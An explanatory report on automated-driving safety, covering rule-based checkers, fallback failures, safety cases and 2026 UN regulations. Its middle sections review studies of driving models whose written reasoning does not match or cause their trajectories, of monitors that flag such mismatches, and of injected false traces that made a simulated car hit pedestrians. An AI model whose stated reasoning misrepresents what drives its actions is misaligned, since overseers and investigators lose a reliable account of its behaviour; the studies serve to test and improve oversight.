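A safety checker can fail to protect a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. If the pedestrian is in view but missing from the checker's object list, the checker calculates safe gaps without them, and its proof doesn't show that the car will avoid them. If the van hides the pedestrian completely, even perfect perception doesn't help. For this case, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the car to drive as if a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly step out. A car that hits a child who appears 12 metres ahead may therefore have followed RSS throughout, provided it responded properly once the child was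 visible.

A stricter checker could assume a child is behind every van. With the same half-second delay and braking as in the earlier pedestrian example, the car would have to slow from 40 km/h to 34 km/h to stop within 12 metres, or to 19 km/h to stop within 5 metres. The proof doesn't determine which of these speeds to require, so someone has to choose.

A car can also satisfy every distance rule and still break the law, for example by passing a stopped school bus slowly and 2 metres to the side. The law exists because children step out from in front of the bus, and RSS may let the car assume they won't. Engineers can add the law as another condition, such as "if a school bus ahead has its stop arm out, the car does not pass it". Lin and colleagues do this for German rules on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits, which they write as formulas that software can check. But a stop-arm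 rule needs exceptions, which make such laws hard to specify, and it works only if the car recognises the stop arm.

Such a rule could also have caught the human error in Austin in January 2026, when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a bus had no active signals. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. Nobody can verify that the patient will use it correctly, so the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does. Similarly, a robotaxi could be programmed not to pass an extended stop arm solely because a remote assistant says the bus has no active signals.

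Rules can also conflict. In Lin and colleagues' junction example, the car could avoid a collision by slowing down in its lane, but it was already going too fast to keep the legal distance without braking abruptly. Another rule forbids abrupt braking without good reason. No action satisfied both rules, so the software switched to its fail-safe trajectory and stopped the car.

### When the fallback causes the harm

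A car has nowhere to go that is as safe as the usually empty sky above an aircraft that pulls up. The car's minimal risk condition may be a stop in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it, or a stop at the roadside, which it must first reach.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In a recall filing the following month, Cruise explained that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and that the car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

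Pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts, but it was terrible here because the software had not detected the person under the car. Fallbacks depend on correct information as much as planners do, and they take over when that information is most likely to be wrong. A crash can damage sensors and put people in places the software does not account for. Cruise changed its software so that cars would stay put after certain crashes, which prevents this kind of harm but leaves more cars stopped in traffic.

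Stopping can also be dangerous, especially when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

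Delays can grow suddenly when cars request help faster than assistants can respond. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait about five more minutes. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this queue. Whether a stop counts as a minimal risk condition can depend on how many other cars in the fleet are stopping at once and whether an ambulance needs to get past them.

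### Checkers in current designs

Waymo calls the validation layer in its cars "separate and rigorous", but does not explain which rules it applies or what happens after it rejects a trajectory. If the layer was active in the Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones in 2026, it did not reject those trajectories in time, so it either did not check for closed lanes or had no information that the lanes were closed.

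In NVIDIA's design, an arbitration layer chooses in real time between the trajectories of a classical stack and a reasoning stack, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special. This resembles the simplex architecture only if engineers can trust the classical stack and have a proven rule for switching to it. Otherwise, the arbitration layer has to pick the better of two unproven plans. An arbitration layer that only checks for free space would not reject a plan to drive past a burning vehicle, even if the reasoning stack had planned to stop.

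The arbiter could always pick the more cautious plan. The car would then miss a hazard only if both stacks missed it, but it would brake needlessly whenever either stack did. If each stack brakes needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres, the car would do so about once every 500 kilometres. It also isn't always clear which plan is more cautious, for example when one stack brakes in front of a lorry and the other changes lanes.

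### A VLM that adjusts the safety envelope

A safety envelope with fixed limits is either too loose for snow or too strict for dry roads. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to adjust the limits. Every two seconds, the VLM looks at an image from the front camera and labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. A table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet ones and 0.2 for snow. The other labels determine how much extra distance the car leaves for poor visibility. A conventional controller, which updates 20 times a second, then drives the car within these limits.

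The envelope includes an RSS distance rule, a rule for staying in the lane, and the limit

√(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ²) ≤ *μg*,

where *a*ₓ is the acceleration from braking or speeding up, *a*ᵧ is the sideways acceleration from steering, and *g* is gravity. A tyre has a limited amount of grip, so a car that brakes hard has less left for steering. On snow the total is only about 2 metres per second squared.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator with a car ahead that suddenly braked to a stop. With an envelope fixed for dry, clear conditions, the car succeeded in 44 of 54 runs, including only 9 of the 18 on snow, where most failures involved sliding out of the lane. With the VLM, it succeeded in all 54. These runs were three repeats of 18 scenarios, so they provide less information than 54 different scenarios would. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure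 rate would be 5.6% by the rule of three.

Yang and colleagues say the envelope formally guarantees bounds on the car's motion, but on a slippery road the guarantee holds only if the VLM identifies the surface correctly. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter VLM labelled all four conditions correctly in 42.5% of test images. Fine-tuning raised this to 98.3%, though on images from the same simulator. The VLM has no label for black ice, which can look like a wet or even a dry road. It also takes 1.2 seconds to process an image, so each label is based on an image more than 3 seconds old by the time a new label replaces it. At 90 km/h, the car travels about 80 metres in that time.

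The design fails in a fairly benign way. Dry and clear are the least restrictive labels, so a wrong label can't make the limits looser than those of the fixed envelope. A developer could reasonably add such a VLM to a car whose fixed envelope is already adequate for its operational design domain (ODD). Using the VLM to extend the ODD to snow would be much harder to justify, because the car's safety would then depend on the VLM.

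### How independent is the checker?

A checker can only help if it notices hazards that the planner got wrong. For a pedestrian in the car's path,

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(checker misses, given that the model missed).

If the checker gets its object list from the model, it misses every pedestrian the model misses and adds no protection against these failures. If it has its own sensor and detects 90% of the pedestrians the model misses, it removes 90% of these failures. Engineers have to measure this detection rate on cases where the model failed. A checker that detects 99.9% of all pedestrians may detect a much smaller share of those the model misses, since a person in dark clothes at night is hard for both to detect.

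Waymo's validation layer appears to depend at least partly on the model it checks, since Waymo says the model also supplies object representations and signals for validation. Such a layer can still catch a trajectory that runs through a pedestrian the model has detected, which is useful when the planner samples trajectories at random. But it would not catch a trajectory through a pedestrian the model missed unless it also used sensor data directly. A monitor that compares a model's written reasoning with its trajectory has the same limitation.

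A checker is easiest to make independent of the driving model when it looks for solid objects. A simple program can use lidar or radar readings to detect that something is in the way without identifying it. Recognising a school bus's stop arm, a police officer's gesture or a closed lane takes far more interpretation, and usually a second neural network, which engineers can't fully verify either. A second network from another developer, trained on other data, would probably make different mistakes, but it could still be wrong in the same unusual scenes, because both training sets are likely to lack them.

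### The cost of false alarms

A checker that evaluates ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000 raises a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. If each one makes the car brake hard, passengers will complain and drivers behind may not stop in time. Intervening is worthwhile only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

where *p* is the probability that an alarm is correct, *B* is the average harm that a correct intervention prevents and *C* is the average harm that a false one causes. If *B* is a thousand times *C*, at least one alarm in about a thousand has to be correct. The calibrated VLM monitor from the previous section would fall short of this in normal driving, where only about one of its alarms in 5,800 would be correct.

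Strict distance rules also slow an automated car down in traffic. A gap of 40 metres at 72 km/h is two seconds of driving, and many people leave less. Other cars will keep moving into the gap, so the automated car will keep dropping back to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the limits involve a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set them.

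Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the checker wait for confirmation, but the delay adds to the response time *ρ*. If the checker needs half a second of consecutive alarms before it acts, the response time in the RSS example rises from 0.5 to 1 second and the required gap from 40 to 56.5 metres. A gentler first response, such as easing off the accelerator while the checker collects more evidence, does less harm when the alarm is false, but it helps only if the car still has enough room to brake hard afterwards.

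## The model's stated reasoning as safety evidence

NVIDIA says that the reasoning traces of its Alpamayo models, which describe what the car will do and why, make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation" and can support the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* describes the underlying bet that companies will find it easier to get a car approved, and to defend what it did, if its manoeuvres come with stated reasons.

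What a reader can learn about the car from a trace depends on three properties:

- Accuracy: the trace is true of the scene.
- Consistency: the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre that the trace announces.
- Faithfulness: the trace reflects what caused the trajectory.

Each can hold without the other two. Take the trace "Stop because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind the van":

| What happens | Accurate | Consistent | Faithful |
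|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian is there, but the car drives on, as it would have with any other text | Yes | No | No |
| There is no pedestrian, and the car stops because of a red light | No | Yes | No |
| The model mistakes a post for a pedestrian, and this makes the car slow down, but it doesn't stop | No | No | Yes |

A trace that is accurate and consistent but not faithful is the hardest to catch. If the pedestrian is there and the car stops, a reviewer will conclude that the model yields to pedestrians. But if the car stopped because the vehicle ahead was braking, it may hit a pedestrian who steps out when no vehicle is ahead. Reviewers can check accuracy and consistency against a recording, but to test faithfulness they have to change the text or the images and run the model again.

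### 150 traces checked by hand

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 traces and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 running in AlpaSim. Annotators first judged each trace without looking at the trajectory. They called a trace reliable if the images supported every fact it used, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning made sense.

Fifty traces (33.3%) failed. Of these, 43 made claims about the scene that were wrong or that the images didn't support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent, with some traces failing in two ways. Lane changes and yielding are among the decisions a reviewer would most want explained, but only 16 of 42 traces about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding were reliable, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping the lane.

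For the 100 reliable traces, the annotators then judged whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre and whether it was safe:

| | Unsafe trajectory | Safe trajectory | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the trace | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Consistent with the trace | 2 | 72 | 3% |

In 26 cases the trajectory did not match the trace, for example by staying in the lane when the trace described a lane change. Only 74 of the original 150 pairs passed both checks.

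The link between inconsistency and danger is unlikely to be due to chance. If there were no link, seven or more of the nine unsafe trajectories would fall among the 26 inconsistent ones only about once in a thousand tries. The strength of the link is much less certain, since 27% of the inconsistent trajectories were unsafe, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 48%. Another eight unsafe trajectories came with unreliable traces, so for almost half of all the unsafe trajectories, the trace was a poor standard of comparison.

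These percentages don't describe ordinary driving, because Yu and colleagues chose scenes and manoeuvres for variety. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second checked ten and agreed with nine of the reliability labels and all the other labels. But in a separate set of hazardous scenes, the second annotator agreed with only 13 of 19 reliability labels and 14 of 18 consistency labels, so another annotator might well have put some of the 150 pairs in a different category.

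### Consistency monitors

A consistency monitor compares the trace with the trajectory while the car drives and raises an alarm if they don't match. This comparison is difficult because it has to account for the shape of the road. In one scene, the trace described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matched the trace.

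Yu and colleagues built three kinds of monitor. One converts the trace and the trajectory into labels such as "steer left" by fixed rules and compares them. Another gives a judge, usually a language model, the trace and the planned positions. The third also gives the judge the car's position relative to the lane. They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where the precision *P* is the share of alarms that are correct and the recall *R* is the share of inconsistent trajectories that the monitor flags. With lane positions, the scores of the four judges rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. Some of the results were:

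| Monitor | Inconsistencies flagged (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, planned positions only | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane positions | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane positions | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

Alpamayo produces a new plan ten times a second. Jev, which picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, took about a tenth of a second per plan, almost fast enough to keep up, but it had the lowest score of the four judges with lane positions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.78 but typically took 3.75 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 42 metres. The researchers didn't time Opus 5.5. Nobody has yet shown that one of these monitors can be both this accurate and fast enough to check every plan.

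An inconsistent trajectory is often harmless, so these monitors raise many more false alarms when they are used to detect danger. The best one flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. If one trajectory in 10,000 were unsafe and these rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 2,500 would be for an unsafe trajectory. The rate of false alarms may be lower in routine driving, where the traces are simpler. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised one judge's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Even so, these alarms are better suited to selecting clips for review than to triggering hard braking.

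People had removed the unreliable traces before this test, and no one can do that in a moving car. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, writes "keep lane since the road is clear" and drives on, the trace still matches the trajectory.

### The earlier Alpamayo model

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) reports worse results for Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5. In 300 runs across 100 scenarios, the traces matched the scene 42.5% of the time, and the average consistency between trace and trajectory was 48.3%. When the plan in the trace was to stop, the car kept going in 37.9% of cases.

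The newer model may well be better, but the two studies also used different methods. According to Yu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 study relied on keywords and simple rules about motion. Their own fixed-rule monitor was wrong in 13 of its 22 alarms, so such a method may exaggerate how often the trajectory departs from the trace. The figure for stopping is harder to attribute to the method, since it doesn't depend on the shape of the road.

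Small changes to the camera images can also change what these models write and where they plan to drive.

### Does the text cause the manoeuvre?

Writing out its reasoning can improve a model's driving even if that reasoning doesn't explain how the model drives. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the model's decisions and faithful if it reflects how the model makes them. The paper compares Alpamayo on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not evidence of better explanations.

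They also define faithfulness precisely. If *o* is what the model observes, *z* the trace and *a* the trajectory, a model of this type works as

*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z* | *o*) *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*).

In a strictly faithful model, the last factor would be *p*(*a* | *z*), so camera input could affect the trajectory only through the trace. Foutter and colleagues show that such a model's traces would always be consistent, but that consistent traces don't prove a model is faithful. A model could compute the trajectory another way and also generate a matching trace.

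Alpamayo doesn't meet this definition, because the network that produces its trajectory also receives information directly from the images. A usable driving model almost certainly needs that information, since "stop for the pedestrian" doesn't include the distance to the pedestrian. It is more useful to ask whether changing the meaning of the reasoning trace changes the manoeuvre.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' reasoning traces affect their driving by replacing the traces with other texts in the CARLA simulator. When Alpamayo 1.5 was given a trace about a pedestrian on an empty road, the car travelled about 15 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with its own traces. With a trace about a stopped car, it travelled 20 metres less. In single predictions, a trace about accelerating made the planned path slightly longer. The model therefore responded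 to the meaning of the text.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION, a research model trained on data from the CARLA simulator. They took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another drive, which shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by almost as much, 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres.

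Comparing ORION's texts with its driving would not have revealed this on its own. The texts matched the car's changes of speed in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance, while Alpamayo 1.5's matched in as few as 13%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and trajectory respond separately to the same images. Alpamayo scored badly partly because it braked early and then crawled along while its traces still called for slowing down.

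### When a wrong sentence overrides the cameras

A reasoning trace that influences the car can also make it drive unsafely. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted a trace with the false claim that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane. The false trace had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, apparently because the obstacle was so conspicuous. With its own traces, the model stopped every time.

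CARLA's images don't look like the real footage NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on, so the model probably relied more on text than it would on a real street. That reliance is still worrying, because a third of the traces in the Virginia sample were unreliable. The text has to influence the trajectory to explain much about it, but a strong influence means that a hallucinated clear road can contribute to a crash.

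### Why the results differ between models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared four models, mostly on recordings of real driving. They changed the decision stated in a trace, measured how far the trajectory moved, and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras:

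| Model | Changed decision | Deleted text | Blanked cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION (different dataset) | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |

The distances are averages along the trajectory. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text matters more than its content. Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and driving as weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strongly causal in Alpamayo 1.5. The two descriptions are compatible. A change of 0.64 metres is only a fifth of the change when the model loses its cameras, but losing the cameras is an extreme comparison. By the end of the trajectory, the changed decision had moved the car's planned position by about 2 metres, which is enough to make the difference between passing someone and hitting them.

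Part of the difference between models probably comes from how the text reaches the planner. ORION compresses its text into a single planning token, which could lose much of the meaning, whereas Alpamayo's planner has access to the model's internal results for the whole trace.

NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between trace and trajectory, and reports that this improved consistency by 37%. Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing the trace had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1, and attribute the difference to this training. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A reward for agreement can also teach a model to describe its plan better without making the plan depend on the description.

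Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model for consistency at every step, from the description of the scene to the trajectory. Its reasoning traces were fully consistent in 61% of cases, compared with 43% when they rewarded only accurate trajectories, but its trajectory error was about 4% larger. They then used an image generator to add hazards to 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both its trace and its trajectory in about five scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in about three (4.6%). In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

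Some differences come from how the results were measured. Manalu and colleagues report that AutoVLA went to the side it had announced in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155. They judged the side by where the trajectory ended. If they measured this from the car's original heading, they would have counted the nudge around the rubbish bin as a contradiction, so the figure for Alpamayo may be too low. They also found that when they erased from the images an object that an Alpamayo trace had cited, the new traces no longer mentioned it, so the traces do depend on what the cameras see.

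### Following an instruction

Another way to test whether language controls a driving model is to give it passengers' instructions. If half the instructions say to turn left and half say to go straight, a car that ignores them and always turns left will still obey half. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran each scene twice, with two feasible but mutually exclusive instructions, and counted a paired success only if the model followed the instruction in both runs.

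Across the main systems tested in CARLA, 93.2% of successful runs had no successful counterpart. In reconstructed real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 never collided or left the road, but it had no paired successes. The criteria were strict, so the instructions may have had some effect without producing a full success. Instructions are also inputs, whereas the model writes its own traces. Even so, the result fits the pattern in the other experiments that text can shift what Alpamayo 1.5 does without reliably determining it.

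### What engineers can do with traces now

NVIDIA says reasoning traces help engineers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. A trace is a good starting point, but the diagnosis needs an experiment. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and its trace reads "keep lane since the road is clear". The model may not have detected the pedestrian, or it may have done so but followed its own mistaken text. Engineers can replay the scene with a correct trace inserted. If the car now brakes, the mistaken text probably contributed to the failure. If it still doesn't brake, correcting the text isn't enough, and engineers need to look at the images and the planner.

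Engineers can also search millions of recorded reasoning traces for words such as "school bus" or "cones", and review the clips in which the car's actions didn't match the trace. False alarms do little harm here because no car has to brake. The search will miss every hazard left out of the traces, so it can't show how many were left out.

A reasoning trace cannot guarantee that the action that follows it is safe. Even an accurate and consistent trace shows only that the model described the scene correctly and that its plan matched the description. It does not show that the car will brake early enough, or that it would behave the same way on the next street. NVIDIA calls for further testing of both the individual components and the whole system before anyone deploys a product based on Alpamayo 2 Super.

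Investigators also need to know which model wrote the trace. Alpamayo 2 Super runs in a data centre, and developers can use it to comment on the driving of a smaller model in the car. Its explanation of a crash would then be one model's interpretation of another's behaviour. The car's own model may not have written a trace at the time of the crash, because Alpamayo 2 Edge, the version for cars, writes one only when it treats a scene as difficult.

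## The safety case and how regulators use it

A safety case is a document in which a developer combines road miles, tests, proofs and other evidence into one argument that a car is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is necessary because no single method is enough. The first global rules for automated driving, from June 2026, make the safety case central to judging a car.

### Claim, evidence, argument and assumptions

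The claim states what is supposed to be true, and the evidence consists of test results, records and proofs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are whatever the argument takes for granted. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), on low-speed automated vehicles, requires the argument to show that the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim. It also proposes that the manufacturer provide a system safety case and that the company running the service provide a deployment safety case.

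Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim at the top splits into smaller claims, and these split again until each one is narrow enough for a test or a record to support it. Every split is also a claim that the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

### A small case for a closed lane

One hazard is that a robotaxi could enter a freeway lane closed for construction and hit a worker. The main claim might be that the car drives into at most one of every 100,000 closures on its routes. These numbers are invented.

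| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator knows of 90% of closures in advance and routes the car around them. | Comparison of the operator's map with closures that cars and road crews report | Crews start early, move cones or close a lane after a crash. |
| 2. The car stays out of all but one in 1,000 of the other closures. | Scenario tests in simulation, track tests with real cones, replayed recordings | The tests may lack unusual layouts, and simulated cones may look different to the model. |
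| 3. A separate checker stops 90% of the trajectories that would still enter. | Proof that the checker rejects any trajectory through a detected line of cones, and tests of how often it detects the line | The checker may miss the same cones as the model. |
| 4. A car that enters anyway stops or leaves without endangering the crew, and warns the other cars. | Track tests and drills with remote staff | The next car may arrive before the warning. |

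The first three claims combine into the main one:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Claim 4 doesn't affect this number, but it limits the harm when the other three fail.

The first claim is the easiest to test, because a fleet passes many road closures and its operator can count how many were missing from the map. To support the second, by the rule of three, the cars must handle 3,000 unmapped closures without a mistake. A simulator can run that many quickly, but the result depends on how well the simulated closures match real ones.

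Engineers can test the third claim only on closures that the driving model gets wrong. To be 95% sure that the checker stops at least 90% of the model's wrong trajectories, they need to see it stop 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%). If the model fails once in 1,000 closures, finding 29 failures takes about 29,000 tests. A search program would find failures faster, but those failures might not be typical.

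The main claim could be false even if each piece of evidence is accurate, because the multiplication also assumes that the measured rates apply to closures missing from the map. Those are often emergency closures, with fewer cones and signs, and engineers may have measured the car on planned ones. If the car fails once in 100 emergency closures and the checker stops only half of the bad trajectories there, the combined rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 2,000, which is 50 times the target.

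If the fleet passes 2,000 closures a week, the claim allows about one entry a year, and the fleet would need almost three years without an entry to confirm it. Refuting it can be much quicker. At the claimed rate, three independent entries in one week would happen less than once in 500,000 weeks. If three cars each entered a closure on one day, as happened near Burlingame in November 2026, either the claimed rate would be wrong or the cars would be making the same mistake.

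### Instructions that the car should refuse

Older safety cases don't cover the hazard created by a car that takes instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell it to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for the part of a safety case that addresses this hazard, and applies them to SimLingo, the research model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

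The first step is a standard hazard analysis. It lists five functions SimLingo should perform, such as processing camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and being at an intersection. For each situation, it covers what would happen if a function failed, how severe and likely the harm would be, and whether anyone could still prevent it. The new step is to also list "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is safe.

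Two patterns follow from this, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. A developer fills in the details of its own car and keeps dividing the claims into smaller ones until it has evidence for each.

The top-level claim in the SimLingo safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe to use. The stated context limits this claim to a camera-only system in the CARLA simulator, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The example shows how to organise a safety argument, but it doesn't measure how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions, which a safety engineer would want to know next.

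The branches of such a case also depend on each other more than a tree diagram suggests. Yu and colleagues stress that whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the context. "Reverse" is dangerous only if something is behind the car, so a model that overlooks a pedestrian there will fail both to perceive the hazard and to reject the instruction. Evidence that the model refuses dangerous instructions in clear scenes would not apply to scenes it misreads.

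The same pattern can apply to people other than passengers. In the closed-lane case, it would require evidence that the car will not drive between the cones when a remote assistant mistakenly tells it to.

### Waymo's predictions and observations

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach, in which the main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into those from the car's hardware and software architecture, those from its driving behaviour, and those from running the service. It separately assesses how credible the argument and the evidence are.

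Before release, Waymo predicts how safe its cars will be, based on simulation, scenario tests and checks on its own process. Once the cars are in service, it can compare that prediction with what happens, including the crash statistics on its Safety Impact Hub. If those statistics turned out worse than predicted, Waymo would know that its way of judging readiness was too optimistic.

This comparison works only if the developer observes the right things. A crash rate would not have included the three Waymo cars that entered the closure near Burlingame, because they hit nobody. Waymo has published its framework and the results of several methods, but not the complete safety case with all its thresholds, so outsiders can't see what Waymo had predicted about closures.

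### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two regulations with matching technical requirements. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, which include the United States and China. UN Regulation 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, the UK and the US, voted for the global regulation and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

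Under the regulations, a manufacturer and its assessors have to do roughly the following:

1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system for finding and reducing risks throughout the life of the automated driving system (ADS), and auditors examine it.
2. The manufacturer tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must also show that these test environments are credible. A late amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires it to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.
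3. It writes a safety case showing that the car can safely perform the whole driving task in its operational design domain (ODD).
4. Assessors examine the case and check its claims, including with confirmatory tests.
5. After release, the manufacturer monitors the cars, reports safety-related incidents and failures, and keeps recorded data available for investigators.

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a law firm's summary, says the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft regulation did not prescribe a single performance metric. The manufacturer would therefore choose the one-in-100,000 limit in the closed-lane case. An assessor would have to judge whether that limit matches the performance of a competent and careful driver,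 with little data on how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

A separate guidance document helps with such judgements but leaves much of the decision open. An agreed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, and that no single approach is presumed better. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a proposal on testing the fallback response. The proposal encourages manufacturers to justify their scenarios and the number of tests, but drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing that number. Assessors may choose confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and may run them in simulation.

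In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in the regulations that have no matching instructions for assessors, as well as instructions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafters submitted a new version of the guidance in November and planned for it to be adopted in March 2027.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The global regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't.

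### Rules that do not yet single out learned planners

The regulations apply to any technology, so they cover end-to-end models. The working group has only begun to discuss whether these models need their own requirements. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the group list the problems before deciding on amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the concerns are that outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

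Under another guidance proposal, a manufacturer whose car collides during testing must analyse the root cause. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer must show how it dealt with the causes before approval. In a modular car, this could mean finding and correcting a rule. With an end-to-end model, the developer may only be able to say that it added similar scenes to the training data and the model now passes. An assessor would then need new scenarios to check whether the developer had corrected the cause or only that one case.

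According to GlobalAutoRegs, end-to-end systems are on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the group's final proposals are due by January 2029. Cars with learned planners will therefore probably be assessed under the general rules for at least two years.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a car before sale. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, not how well software drives. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), approval systems rely mostly on evidence from before sale, while the US relies mostly on reports from after sale, which regulators search for defects. NHTSA's proposals to adapt two standards to automated cars were still pending in July 2026.

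NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones, and is taking comments until July 2027. For now, federal pressure comes mainly through investigations and recalls, and some states require permits. California used its permit power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The evidence it wants before lifting the ban amounts to one branch of a safety case, but the state requested it only after the hazard appeared.

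The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising cars in use. In July 2026, Gardner wrote that much of the secondary legislation and guidance was still to come, and expected the UN rules to shape the technical requirements.

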